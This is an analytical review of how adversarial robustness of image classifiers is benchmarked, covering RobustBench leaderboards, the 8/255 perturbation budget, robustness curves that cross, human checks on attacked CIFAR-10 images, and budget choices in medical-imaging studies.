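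Extra real photographs helped about as much at first. The 2020 network in the table gained 8.7 points, reaching 65.87%, when its designers also trained it on them. RobustBench marks such entries because the extra data give them a clear advantage, but it doesn't mark entries that use synthetic images. By 2023, networks trained on synthetic images had overtaken every conventionally trained network that used extra photographs.

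Larger networks seem to help mainly when there are enough images to train them. In the 2020 work, moving from a 34-20 to a 70-16 network raised accuracy by only 0.3 points when no extra images were used. With 100 million synthetic images, accuracy rose from 58.5% for a small ResNet-18 to 63.4% for a 28-10 network and 66.1% for a 70-16 network. The two comparisons start from networks of different sizes, so the contrast is only suggestive.

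The 9-point gain in the TRADES row overstates the effect of changing the loss. TRADES also uses a slightly smaller budget, 0.031, which may account for half a point. Rice, Wong and Kolter got 53.42% without TRADES by using a network twice as wide and stopping training early. Recent changes to the loss have added much less. Of two 28-10 networks trained with 20 million synthetic images, the one with a newer loss scored 67.73% and the other 67.31%.

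Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the share of synthetic training images while keeping the network and training length fixed. The network was a vision transformer, a design that tends to overfit small datasets. Its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% with only the original CIFAR-10 training images, 73.8% with 90% synthetic images, and 73.6% with only synthetic images. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to over 94%. A convolutional network might gain less, but the generator's images had evidently become good enough to replace the real ones almost entirely.

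At AAAI 2025, Wu and colleagues reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy for their largest transformer. The AutoAttack score is 1.26 points above the RobustBench leader's, although they compare it only with an older score of 71.07%. They trained the transformer for 10,000 epochs, and it scored 72.17% after 2,000. Neither the leaderboard copy of April 2026 nor the organisers' own list of May 2026 includes the network, so the figure has no independent confirmation there.

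The leaderboard has slowed down. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust networks on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity list, all published between 2018 and 2024. The drop in submissions may partly explain why the record is two years old.

### What a single budget rewards

Let r_i be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes a network mislabel test image i, with r_i = 0 if it already gets the clean image wrong. For n test images, robust accuracy at a budget ε is then

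$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[r_i > \varepsilon\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a new training method raises r_i from 2/255 to 7/255 on a thousand images. Its score at 8/255 doesn't change. Another method that raises r_i from 7.9/255 to 8.1/255 on the same images gains 10 points. Anything beyond 8/255 earns nothing either.

A fixed budget also lets very small gains count as progress. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a fast training method on a ResNet-18, an improvement of 0.46 points over the best published fast method. That is 46 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points over four runs. The researchers used published figures for the competing methods instead of rerunning them, which they could do because everyone had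 used the same dataset, budget and attack.

Methods that differ little at 8/255 can also differ widely at other budgets. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), free training trails ordinary PGD training by 6.7 points at 8/255, but at 16/255 its robust accuracy is 0%, compared with 22.3% for PGD training.

Several RobustBench entries come from papers with goals other than a high score at 8/255. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* is about larger budgets, yet one of its networks ranks 39th with 58.04%, the best score on the list for a 34-10 network trained without extra or synthetic images. The 38 entries above it rank higher largely because they used more data or bigger networks, so its rank is a poor measure of the method. The paper's smaller ResNet-18 ranks 73rd with 51.06%.

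MMA training, which tries to maximise each image's margin instead of using one fixed radius, ranks 84th with 41.44%. Its network is only four times the basic width, so the rank reflects the network's size as well as the method. The score doesn't measure whether its margins are useful at other distances. Croce and colleagues recognise the problem and note aims such as compression or fast training beneath an entry's title, but these aims don't affect the ranking.

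*Auto-ART*, a 2026 testing framework, retests ten of the CIFAR-10 networks in three norms and at several budgets to find failures that a single score does not show. Some of its settings go far beyond the usual threat model. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the standard 8/255, so failure at that budget is not much evidence of a hidden weakness.

The ranking also leaves out clean accuracy. The sixth-placed entry, MixedNUTS, combines a robust network with an ordinary one and has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, compared with 93.68% and 73.71% for the leader. Someone who expects few attacks might well prefer MixedNUTS. Bunzel compared the robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones had 7.6 points lower clean accuracy on average. Papers usually report the robust network's clean accuracy but not what the same design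 achieves with ordinary training, so readers can't easily see this difference.

### How high the score can go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computation could solve CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between synthetic and real images that is zero for a perfect generator. To the results they fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

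$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and dataset grow, while E remains. B and E also depend on the quality of the images. The formula accurately predicted losses on data from two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

Using computation more efficiently also helped them. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters, too many for the amount of training it received. With the same training budget, a network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images, reached 71.59%, about a percentage point higher. They then used a larger budget to train the network that reached 73.71%.

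The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with a perfect generator and unlimited images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024. The paper's best network took a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion. It also assumes the same kind of network and training throughout, and the transformer results suggest that a better design could change the estimate.

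A plateau below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong or that some of the attacked images no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. GPT-4 and three members of the team classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the clean versions, and on average they did 25% worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones.

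The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four classifiers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 28% of those shown and 7.3% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people and the network made the same mistake because the attack had made the image look like another class. In the others, no class was clear.

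| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human average | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The human figures assume that people would correctly classify the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, but nobody tested this. People saw only the other 2,629 and classified about 64% of them correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4. The human average of 90.46% is close to the predicted plateau, but it comes from only three researchers, and the network's remaining errors at the plateau may not be on the images that people got wrong.

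Some of the 2,629 images may also have been unclear from the start. The network has 93.68% clean accuracy, so it misclassified 632 of them without any attack. People were less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so the attacks did reduce their accuracy, but may not have caused all 727 failures.

If the 727 images have lost their original labels, a classifier that labels images as people do can't score more than 92.7% on the standard list, and the human estimate suggests that the limit may be closer to 90%. A higher score would mean that the classifier still finds the original label in images where people don't. That might be possible, just as rounding recovers an MNIST digit from heavy noise, but the score would no longer measure agreement with human judgement. The leader therefore has perhaps 17 to 19 points left to gain rather than 26.

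Even this ceiling may be too high, because AutoAttack targeted the network, and an attack aimed at people could probably change what they see in other images too. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their human figures don't measure performance under a direct attack. They also cite earlier findings that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. As networks improve, successful attacks may have to change the picture in ways people notice, so the number of invalid images could rise with the scores.

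The study is the most direct test so far of the requirement that Croce and colleagues state for their budgets, and 8/255 appears to fail it on a minority of images. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, because an attacker can make a blurred deer look like a horse without reaching another photograph in the dataset.

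Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the test and, in the longer run, designing attacks that preserve the label. Removal is easier, but the 727 images became invalid under attacks on one particular network. Attacks on another network would produce different images, which someone would also have to check.

### Whether the test is too strong

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues had already called AutoAttack at 8/255 "unrealistically strong" in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), arguing that its perturbations are so easy to detect that an attacker could hardly use them in practice.

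Their detector computes the Fourier transform of an image, which separates it into coarse and fine patterns, and passes the strength of each pattern to a simple classifier. They trained an ordinary wide residual network on CIFAR-10, attacked it in six ways and measured how often an attack both fooled the network and escaped the detector. The table gives the results for five of the attacks, with a random forest as the detector's classifier.

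| Attack | Fools the network | Fools the network undetected |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100.0% | 42.7% |
| DeepFool | 100.0% | 53.3% |

The detector caught FGSM and PGD as reliably as AutoAttack, so the problem isn't specific to AutoAttack. It missed Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which search for the smallest change that fools the network. A tiny change is enough to fool an undefended network, so an attack allowed the full 8/255 changes the image much more than necessary. Fooling a robust network takes a larger change, which is presumably easier to detect, but Lorenz and colleagues tested only an undefended one. They repeated the AutoAttack tests with smaller budgets on ImageNet and face images, and concluded that other attacks were still better at evading the detector.

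They also argue that results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger images. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, 11.0% of AutoAttack's perturbations went undetected, compared with 4.3% at 64 by 64. PGD showed nearly the same decline, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner remained hard to detect at every size.

These results support only the conclusion that someone attacking an undefended network behind this detector shouldn't use AutoAttack at 8/255. They don't show that the detector is secure, because none of the attacks was designed to fool it. The original tests of the ImageNet denoiser had the same gap.

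RobustBench is meant to make defences comparable. Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and found it unclear which defences worked. Attacks designed for each defence are more thorough, but they take a lot of time and the results are hard to compare. AutoAttack runs the same demanding test on every network, and the table of failed claims shows that the field badly needed one. The organisers don't present the benchmark as a simulation of a real attacker, and they warn that a good score doesn't make a network safe to deploy.

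Lorenz and colleagues worry that such a strong test could hold back methods that would be useful in practice. That is a fair objection to treating the ranking as the only goal, but a weaker attack isn't a good remedy. A network may stay accurate under FGSM at 8/255 only because the attack is too weak. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 study of image classifiers in general, cites their criticism and uses FGSM and PGD for its main results, partly because AutoAttack reduced nearly all non-robust networks to below 10% accuracy and so couldn't separate them. AutoAttack with a smaller budget, such as 1/255, could also have separated them. It would probably leave many of them with some accuracy and still give a reasonably tight upper bound on their robustness to changes of that size.

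## What happens to the rankings when the budget changes

Each RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks at a single budget. At a budget of zero, a network's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy, and it cannot rise as the budget grows. Networks may lose accuracy at different rates, so the one that leads at 8/255 may trail at 4/255 or 12/255. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) plotted accuracy against the budget for 16 networks, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, using 15 attacks. The order changed with the budget in many of their tests, and they urged researchers to present these robustness curves as their main results.

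### A reversal between 4/255 and 8/255

Two CIFAR-10 defences, random self-ensemble (RSE) and Convex, change places within the range of budgets researchers normally use. RSE injects random noise into the network and averages its predictions over the noise. Convex uses certified training at 2/255, based on the linear relaxation of Wong and colleagues. Dong and colleagues attacked both with the basic iterative method (BIM), which is nearly the same as PGD but has no random starting point.

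The measurements for each network were its accuracy at 8/255 and the median size of the smallest perturbation that fooled it. The median is the budget at which accuracy has fallen to 50%, so it gives a second point on the curve of accuracy against budget.

| L-infinity budget | RSE | Convex |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.1% | 66.3% |
| 0.016 (about 4/255) | above 50% | 50% |
| 0.018 (about 4.6/255) | 50% | below 50% |
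| 0.031 (8/255) | 23.5% | 34.3% |

RSE starts almost 20 points ahead but is nearly 11 points behind at 8/255 (0.031), so the curves cross between 0.018 and 0.031. RSE would have looked better in a test at 4/255 alone.

The ranking also depends on the attack. Under DeepFool, RSE is slightly ahead of Convex at 8/255, with 35.9% accuracy against 32.9%. Under NES, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, RSE keeps 79.7%, presumably because its random noise makes those estimates inaccurate. But every attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, so the fair comparison uses the most damaging attack on each network. With those attacks, Convex still leads at 8/255, with 32.9% against 23.5%, and RSE still has the larger median, 0.018 against 0.015.

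Dong and colleagues highlight a different pair, TRADES and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Under attacks with full access to the network, TRADES was more accurate at a budget of 0.05 and less accurate at 0.15. A budget of 0.15 is about 38/255, almost five times the standard, and many images are probably hard to recognise after a change of that size, so a reversal there matters less than one between 4/255 and 8/255.

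According to their appendix, Dong and colleagues computed the curves by running a binary search over epsilon for each image to find the smallest budget at which the attack worked, with 20 BIM steps per trial when the attacker had full access. This saves computation, but it assumes that an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one. A curve built this way can never rise, so it can't show when an attack does worse at a larger budget, as one of the DEEPSEC attacks did on MNIST.

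### Why curves cross

RSE classifies many images correctly, but a lot of them lie close to a decision boundary, where a small perturbation is enough to change the prediction. Convex classifies fewer images correctly, but those lie further from a boundary.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) similarly suggests that clean and robust accuracy may conflict simply because ordinary and robust networks perform best at different budgets. Clean accuracy is robust accuracy at a budget of zero. The researchers also looked for a rigorous reason for the usual budget of 0.03, but found none and suspect that the choice is purely empirical.

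*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed robustness curves as a way to study robustness without first choosing a threshold. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, proved that no fixed list of budgets can settle a comparison in general. For any two finite lists with no budget in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has lower error at every budget on the first list and the other has lower error at every budget on the second.

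The construction needs only one dimension. Let d be the largest budget of interest, and suppose all images of one class lie to the left of −d and all images of the other lie to the right of d. One classifier has its boundary at −d and the other at d. At budgets up to d, an attack can make each classifier misclassify only images of the class next to its boundary. If the images of the two classes are placed at alternating distances from these boundaries, the classifiers take turns having the higher robust accuracy as the budget grows.

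This also happens with real networks. Risse and colleagues tested published CIFAR-10 networks with the same small design, which has two convolutional layers. They reported errors under PGD, and the table gives the corresponding accuracies.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Linear relaxation (Wong and Kolter) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
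| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the methods at 1/255 but the worst of the four robust ones at 8/255, where it is only a point behind the third. The linear relaxation goes from 5 points behind adversarial training to 19 points ahead, gaining with each increase in the budget. The networks share a design, so their size can't explain the reversal. But they are very small by current standards, and PGD ran with a software library's default settings, so the exact figures call for some caution.

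Few papers at the time tested enough budgets to show such a change. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five for a few budgets, and only five for a wide range. Three of those last five were about randomized smoothing, which produces a radius for each image anyway.

They also looked for signs that training had adapted to one particular budget, which a curve can reveal but not prevent. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the curves of networks trained at 0.1 changed slope at about 0.1. This could mean that training had moved the decision boundaries just beyond that distance and no further. The accuracy of the 2017 MNIST network similarly dropped just above 0.3.

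Changing the norm can also change which curves cross. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, the smallest successful perturbation of an image x that it classifies correctly is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

Changing the norm multiplies every distance by the same factor, so the curve stretches horizontally but otherwise keeps its shape. The factor depends on w, so two classifiers' curves generally stretch by different amounts and may cross in L2 without crossing in L-infinity. Risse and colleagues found a similar discrepancy between two deep networks at customary budgets. At an L-infinity budget of 2/255, a network trained for L2 robustness beat one trained for several norms, but it lost to that network at an L2 budget of 0.1.

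Researchers still have to decide which budgets matter, and Risse and colleagues suggest looking at how far apart the classes are in each dataset. In their samples, the closest images from different classes were 0.88 apart on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 in a set of German traffic signs. An attacker could turn the two closest signs into the same picture by changing each by half of 0.07, or about 9/255. A budget of 8/255 nearly allows this, but on CIFAR-10 it leaves a wide margin.

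### Testing until accuracy reaches zero

A year before these two studies, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommended plotting accuracy against the budget, mainly to catch broken attacks, which had made many defences look strong. Its nine authors include Goodfellow, Papernot, Mądry and Kurakin, whose own papers had helped establish the usual budgets.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" advises extending the plot of accuracy against budget until the attack succeeds on every image. With no limit, an attacker can always replace the image with one from another class, so an attack that still fails at very large budgets is faulty. Accuracy should also fall steadily as the budget grows, and be no better than random guessing at an L-infinity budget of 0.5.

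They also give rough limits for what people can recognise. A person can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of 0.3, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable. They note that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with another label is below 9, so a claim of median robustness beyond 9 can't be right.

An attack can pass the test at large budgets by finding some perturbation for every image, yet miss much smaller ones that would also work, so the whole curve lies too high. Carlini and colleagues therefore also recommend doubling the number of attack steps to see whether this changes the results, and trying several kinds of attack.

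They kept fixed budgets and still held that an attack can refute a defence's claim only if it stays within the defence's stated limit. Researchers who report a curve make no such claim unless they say which part of it they are prepared to defend.

### Scoring by the smallest perturbation

The older alternative is to drop the budget and measure distance, as Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack does. An untargeted version, as Dong and colleagues write it, minimises

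$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\left(Z(x')_y-\max_{i\ne y}Z(x')_i,\;0\right)$$

Z(x') is the list of class scores for the altered image, and y is the correct class. While the correct class leads, the second term pushes its score down relative to the others. Once another class overtakes it, that term is zero and the attack only minimizes the perturbation. The attack searches for a good value of the constant c, because it never succeeds if c is too small, and the perturbation is bigger than necessary if c is too large. One run per image gives a distance, and sorting the distances gives the whole curve.

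The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge used distances to rank defences. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, describe a contest on TinyImageNet. They thought ImageNet would demand too much computation and considered CIFAR-10 images hard even for people to recognise. Attackers could query a network up to 1,000 times per image but saw only its chosen label. The score of a network m was

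$$\operatorname*{median}_{s\in S}\;\min_{a\in A_5}\;\|s-\hat{s}_a(s,m)\|_2$$

where S is the set of test images, A₅ the five best attacks and ŝ the altered image that attack a produced. Unlike the 2017 competition, which averaged over attacks, the challenge counted only the most successful attack on each image.

If every attack failed on an image, the organisers entered a large distance as a stand-in. They chose the median because an average would have depended heavily on those stand-ins. The three tracks drew more than 3,000 submissions. The winning defences clearly beat the organisers' baselines under the contest rules, but only a small part of the improvement remained when the organisers attacked the same networks with full access.

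A median shows only the distance at which half the images have failed. In the BIM results from Dong and colleagues, JPEG compression and an ensemble called ADP both have a median of 0.008, but they keep 3.2% and 12.2% accuracy at 8/255. RSE has a higher median than Convex but lower accuracy at 8/255. In an extreme case, the CROWN-IBP network on RobustBench has a median of zero because it misclassifies more than half of the clean images, although it is provably robust at 8/255 on almost a third of the test set.

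Accuracy at a fixed budget also can't separate networks that all score zero. An ordinary ResNet and a defence called DeepDefense both score 0.0% at 8/255 under BIM. The median perturbation needed to fool them is 0.002 for the ResNet and 0.001 for DeepDefense, both below one grey level, so DeepDefense did slightly worse than no defence.

Medians also depend on finding the smallest perturbation, which is harder than finding any perturbation within a budget. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) presents an attack that follows the boundary between right and wrong answers. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, it found a median L2 distance of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy on this network under L2 changes as large as 4.5, about four times the distance at which half the digits fail.

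For L-infinity, the same researchers chose a separate budget for each network so that the best attack left it with about 50% accuracy. Differences between attacks show up clearly at that level, but this would be a poor way to compare defences because each network would be tested at a different budget.

### Training at one budget and testing at another

Networks on the standard leaderboards are usually trained and tested at the same budget, but this doesn't necessarily give the best score. In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks at a range of budgets and attacked each with 20-step PGD at several others. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18.

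| Test budget | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 77.9% | 79.1% | 76.7% | 71.0% |
| 4/255 | 56.4% | 65.5% | 68.5% | 65.2% |
| 6/255 | 35.3% | 50.3% | 58.6% | 59.0% |
| 8/255 | 19.4% | 36.2% | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| 10/255 | 9.6% | 24.4% | 39.6% | 45.7% |
| 12/255 | 4.3% | 15.5% | 31.2% | 39.3% |

The four networks have the same design and training method, but their order changes repeatedly. In every row up to 8/255, the best network is one trained at a larger budget than the test. In tests at 8/255, training at 12/255 gained 3.8 points for this network and 0.9 for a much larger wide residual network. Sridhar and colleagues call training at a larger budget overdesigning, and recommend raising the budget until validation error starts to increase. Gowal and colleagues had found something similar for certified networks.

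The table suggests that researchers could raise a method's leaderboard score at 8/255 by training at a larger budget, then credit the gain to something else. A comparison between two training methods is fair only if the training budget was tuned for both. However, Sridhar and colleagues report no AutoAttack results for these networks, and a stronger attack might reduce the gain from the larger budget.

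Training at larger budgets lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on images with common corruptions such as noise and blur, from 82.0% after training at 2/255 to 75.5% at 8/255 and 69.4% at 12/255. Ordinary training gave 66.0%. Sridhar and colleagues report that clean accuracy was around 85% throughout. If so, the network trained at 12/255 loses about 14 points as the attack budget rises from 0 to 2/255, but less than 6 from 2/255 to 4/255. That would be an odd pattern, so its clean accuracy may have been lower.

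### Whole curves for thirty networks

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) computed curves for 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images for each. They combined several attacks that search for the smallest perturbation and kept the smallest one found for each image. They repeatedly gave more queries (forward or backward passes through the network) to whichever attack improved the overall estimate most per query. The largest combination uses 12,000 queries per image.

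They also ranked the networks with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places, and under L-infinity on ImageNet all ten moved by at least two. The CIFAR-10 figure probably overstates how unstable an ordinary L2 leaderboard would be, because only four of those 20 networks were trained specifically for L2. Twelve were trained for L-infinity and the rest for sparse changes or several norms at once, so their curves vary more in shape.

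To rank defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues use the area under each curve. Their Defense Optimality Index is this area divided by the area for a hypothetical best defence, which withstands on each image the largest change that any network in the group withstands. The table shows pairs of networks whose order under L-infinity depends on the score used. Each network is listed under its first author's name.

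| Dataset | Network | Accuracy at standard budget | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cui | 67.9% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gowal (the stronger of two) | 66.7% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Xu | 64.7% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pang | 62.6% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Engstrom | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Addepalli | 51.2% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet | Rodriguez-Munoz | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet | Singh (the highest of three) | 54.0% | 83.9% |
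| ImageNet | Debenedetti | 46.1% | 65.9% |
| ImageNet | Chen | 45.3% | 74.1% |

In each pair, the first network has the higher accuracy at 8/255 or 4/255 and the second has the larger area under its curve, so the two curves must cross. Several of the leads at the standard budget are tiny. The Rodriguez-Munoz network is ahead of Singh's by one image in a thousand, but it comes fourth by area. Scionis and colleagues mention only one L-infinity pair that reverses above the standard budget. If that is the only one, the other pairs must all cross below that budget, which seems unlikely where the areas differ so much.

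Under AutoAttack at 8/255, Engstrom's network scores 51.0% and Addepalli's 51.1%, but Addepalli's has an area about 11% larger. Addepalli's network is probably the ResNet-18 from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, which has 51.06% on RobustBench. If so, a method designed for larger budgets produced an advantage that the standard score doesn't show.

The area has a simple meaning that makes its weaknesses easier to see. If r_i is the smallest successful perturbation for image i, and zero for an image that the network already gets wrong, then

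$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}[r_i>\varepsilon]\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i$$

The area is the average distance, a kind of summary Gu and Rigazio also used in 2014. It weights every budget equally up to the largest that any image withstands, including budgets at which a person might no longer recognise the picture. Doubling the distance for one very robust image can offset losing several others at 8/255. The index therefore doesn't depend on a single epsilon, but it still reflects a judgement about which budgets matter.

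*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) also objects that the area depends on clean accuracy and so can't fairly compare networks that differ in it. This matters for measuring attacks, since an attack shouldn't get credit for images the network already misclassified. It is less of a problem for ranking defences, because errors on clean images should count against a defence too.

Average distance might suit methods that don't train at a single radius, such as MMA training. Any increase in an image's margin would raise the average, but so would greatly increasing the margins of only a few images.

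The ranking also depends on the norm, and testing different values of epsilon within one norm would not show this. The Gowal network that ranks first under L-infinity is 16th under L2. A network trained for L1 robustness is third under L2 and 16th under L-infinity.

### The case for keeping a fixed budget

The usual argument for a fixed budget is that it makes results comparable, which helped to expose the weakness of PixelDefend in 2018. A fixed budget also limits researchers' freedom to choose a flattering test. If robustness curves cross, a researcher who can pick any epsilon can often find one at which a new method wins. The 8/255 budget was chosen in 2017, so it could not have been picked to favour a method from 2026. The theorem of Risse and colleagues therefore supports reporting whole curves rather than letting each paper choose its own epsilon.

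A convention helps with this only if researchers don't design their methods around it. Risse and colleagues found bends in their curves, which suggest that some training adapts to the tested distance, and Sridhar and colleagues' results show how much the choice of training budget can change a score. Publishing the curve alongside the usual number would reveal both effects and keep results comparable, since anyone can read the value at 8/255 off the curve.

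The computation required used to be a better reason for testing at only one budget. In 2020 Risse and colleagues called curves for leading networks computationally very intensive. Scionis and colleagues' full curve takes 12,000 queries per image, less than twice the 6,691 that AutoAttack used at 8/255 alone on one of the strongest CIFAR-10 networks. The ratio is much higher for a weak network, because AutoAttack stops as soon as it succeeds and may need only about 200 queries.

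Rejecting a poor candidate can also take fewer queries. More queries can only lower an estimated curve, so if a new network's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established network's curve after 12,000, the new network ranks lower at every budget. Scionis and colleagues give an example in which this saves two thirds of the work.

AutoAttack still has a small advantage at the budget it was built to test. Under L-infinity, on 13 networks that Scionis and colleagues hadn't used to design their combination of attacks, AutoAttack found accuracies 0.2 points lower on average than the combination did. Their attacks also all rely on gradients, so they would make a defence that hides its gradients look stronger than it is. For now, it is probably safest to run AutoAttack at the standard budget and at a few others on either side, such as 4/255 and 12/255 on CIFAR-10. That would have revealed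 the reversal between RSE and Convex, and two of the five reversals in the ResNet-18 table. Adding 2/255 would reveal the other three.

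## The values carried over to medical images and image-text models

RobustBench has no list for medical images, so researchers who attack medical classifiers have to choose their own budgets. Three papers from 2026 used budgets ranging from 3/255 to 8/255 on MedMNIST, a collection of small biomedical image sets in a standard format. *SORA* and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* study ordinary networks, while Azimi, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *QShield*, add a simulated quantum circuit to such a network.

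| Paper | Images | L-infinity budget | Reason given | Precedent cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SORA* | TissueMNIST, greyscale | 3/255 | keep the change imperceptible and the true label intact | none for this value |
| *SORA* | PathMNIST, colour | 8/255 | none | "all previous works" |
| *Useful nonrobust features* | five MedMNIST sets | 4/255 | none | RobustBench |
| Azimi and colleagues | OrganAMNIST, greyscale CT slices | 8/255 | balance the attack's strength against its visibility | unnamed conventions |

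### Tissue at 3/255 and pathology at 8/255

*SORA* justifies 3/255 by what a person sees, but supports this only with a figure of sample images. Being greyscale can't alone justify a smaller budget, since MNIST is also greyscale and has the largest budget of all. Presumably the difference is that tissue images contain many intermediate tones, so a small change is easier to notice or to mistake for structure.

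The researchers keep 8/255 for PathMNIST, although they describe its textures as finer and its classes as closer together than those of CIFAR-10, which would both be reasons to lower the budget. They report no measured distances between images, so it is unclear whether any two images from different classes are less than 16/255 apart, which would make 8/255 too large.

They also use 8/255 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 224 by 224 pixel images. This budget is twice RobustBench's for ImageNet, so "all previous works" is an overstatement.

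The choice matters because the paper is about catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. The table compares four one-step methods at 8/255. N-FGSM adds extra random noise before the step, and AAER penalises cases where the attack lowers an image's loss.

| Training method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
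|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

N-FGSM and AAER keep some robustness on ImageNet-100 but almost none on PathMNIST. Larger perturbations tend to make catastrophic overfitting worse, so both methods might have avoided it at 4/255, and the new method's lead of more than 33 points might have been much smaller. The researchers searched for better settings for the older methods and found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere, but this search doesn't show what would happen at a smaller budget.

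The new method is tested at 8/255, but its training perturbations can be larger. Training starts from random noise of up to 8/255 and then takes a step of up to 16/255 without clipping the result back to the budget, so a pixel value can move by as much as 24/255. When the researchers clamped the step size on PathMNIST, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 34.1%.

### A check at both 4/255 and 8/255

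*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* cites RobustBench for 4/255 as a common choice for image data, and again in its appendix for 8/255. Both are right, since 4/255 is the ImageNet budget and 8/255 is the CIFAR-10 budget. The medical images were 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as CIFAR-10 images, so choosing a budget by image size would have favoured 8/255.

Unusually, epsilon helps define what the researchers in this study are looking for. They call a feature robust if it still points to the right class after the worst perturbation within the budget, and nonrobust if that perturbation makes it point to another class. Changing epsilon can move a feature from one group to the other.

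To test whether nonrobust features are useful, they first trained a network on ordinary images. They then altered each training image it classified correctly, by at most 4/255, to make the network predict a randomly chosen class. They relabelled each image with that class and trained a new network on these altered images, which look unchanged and mislabelled to a person. If the new network does well on ordinary test images, it must be using patterns that people don't see.

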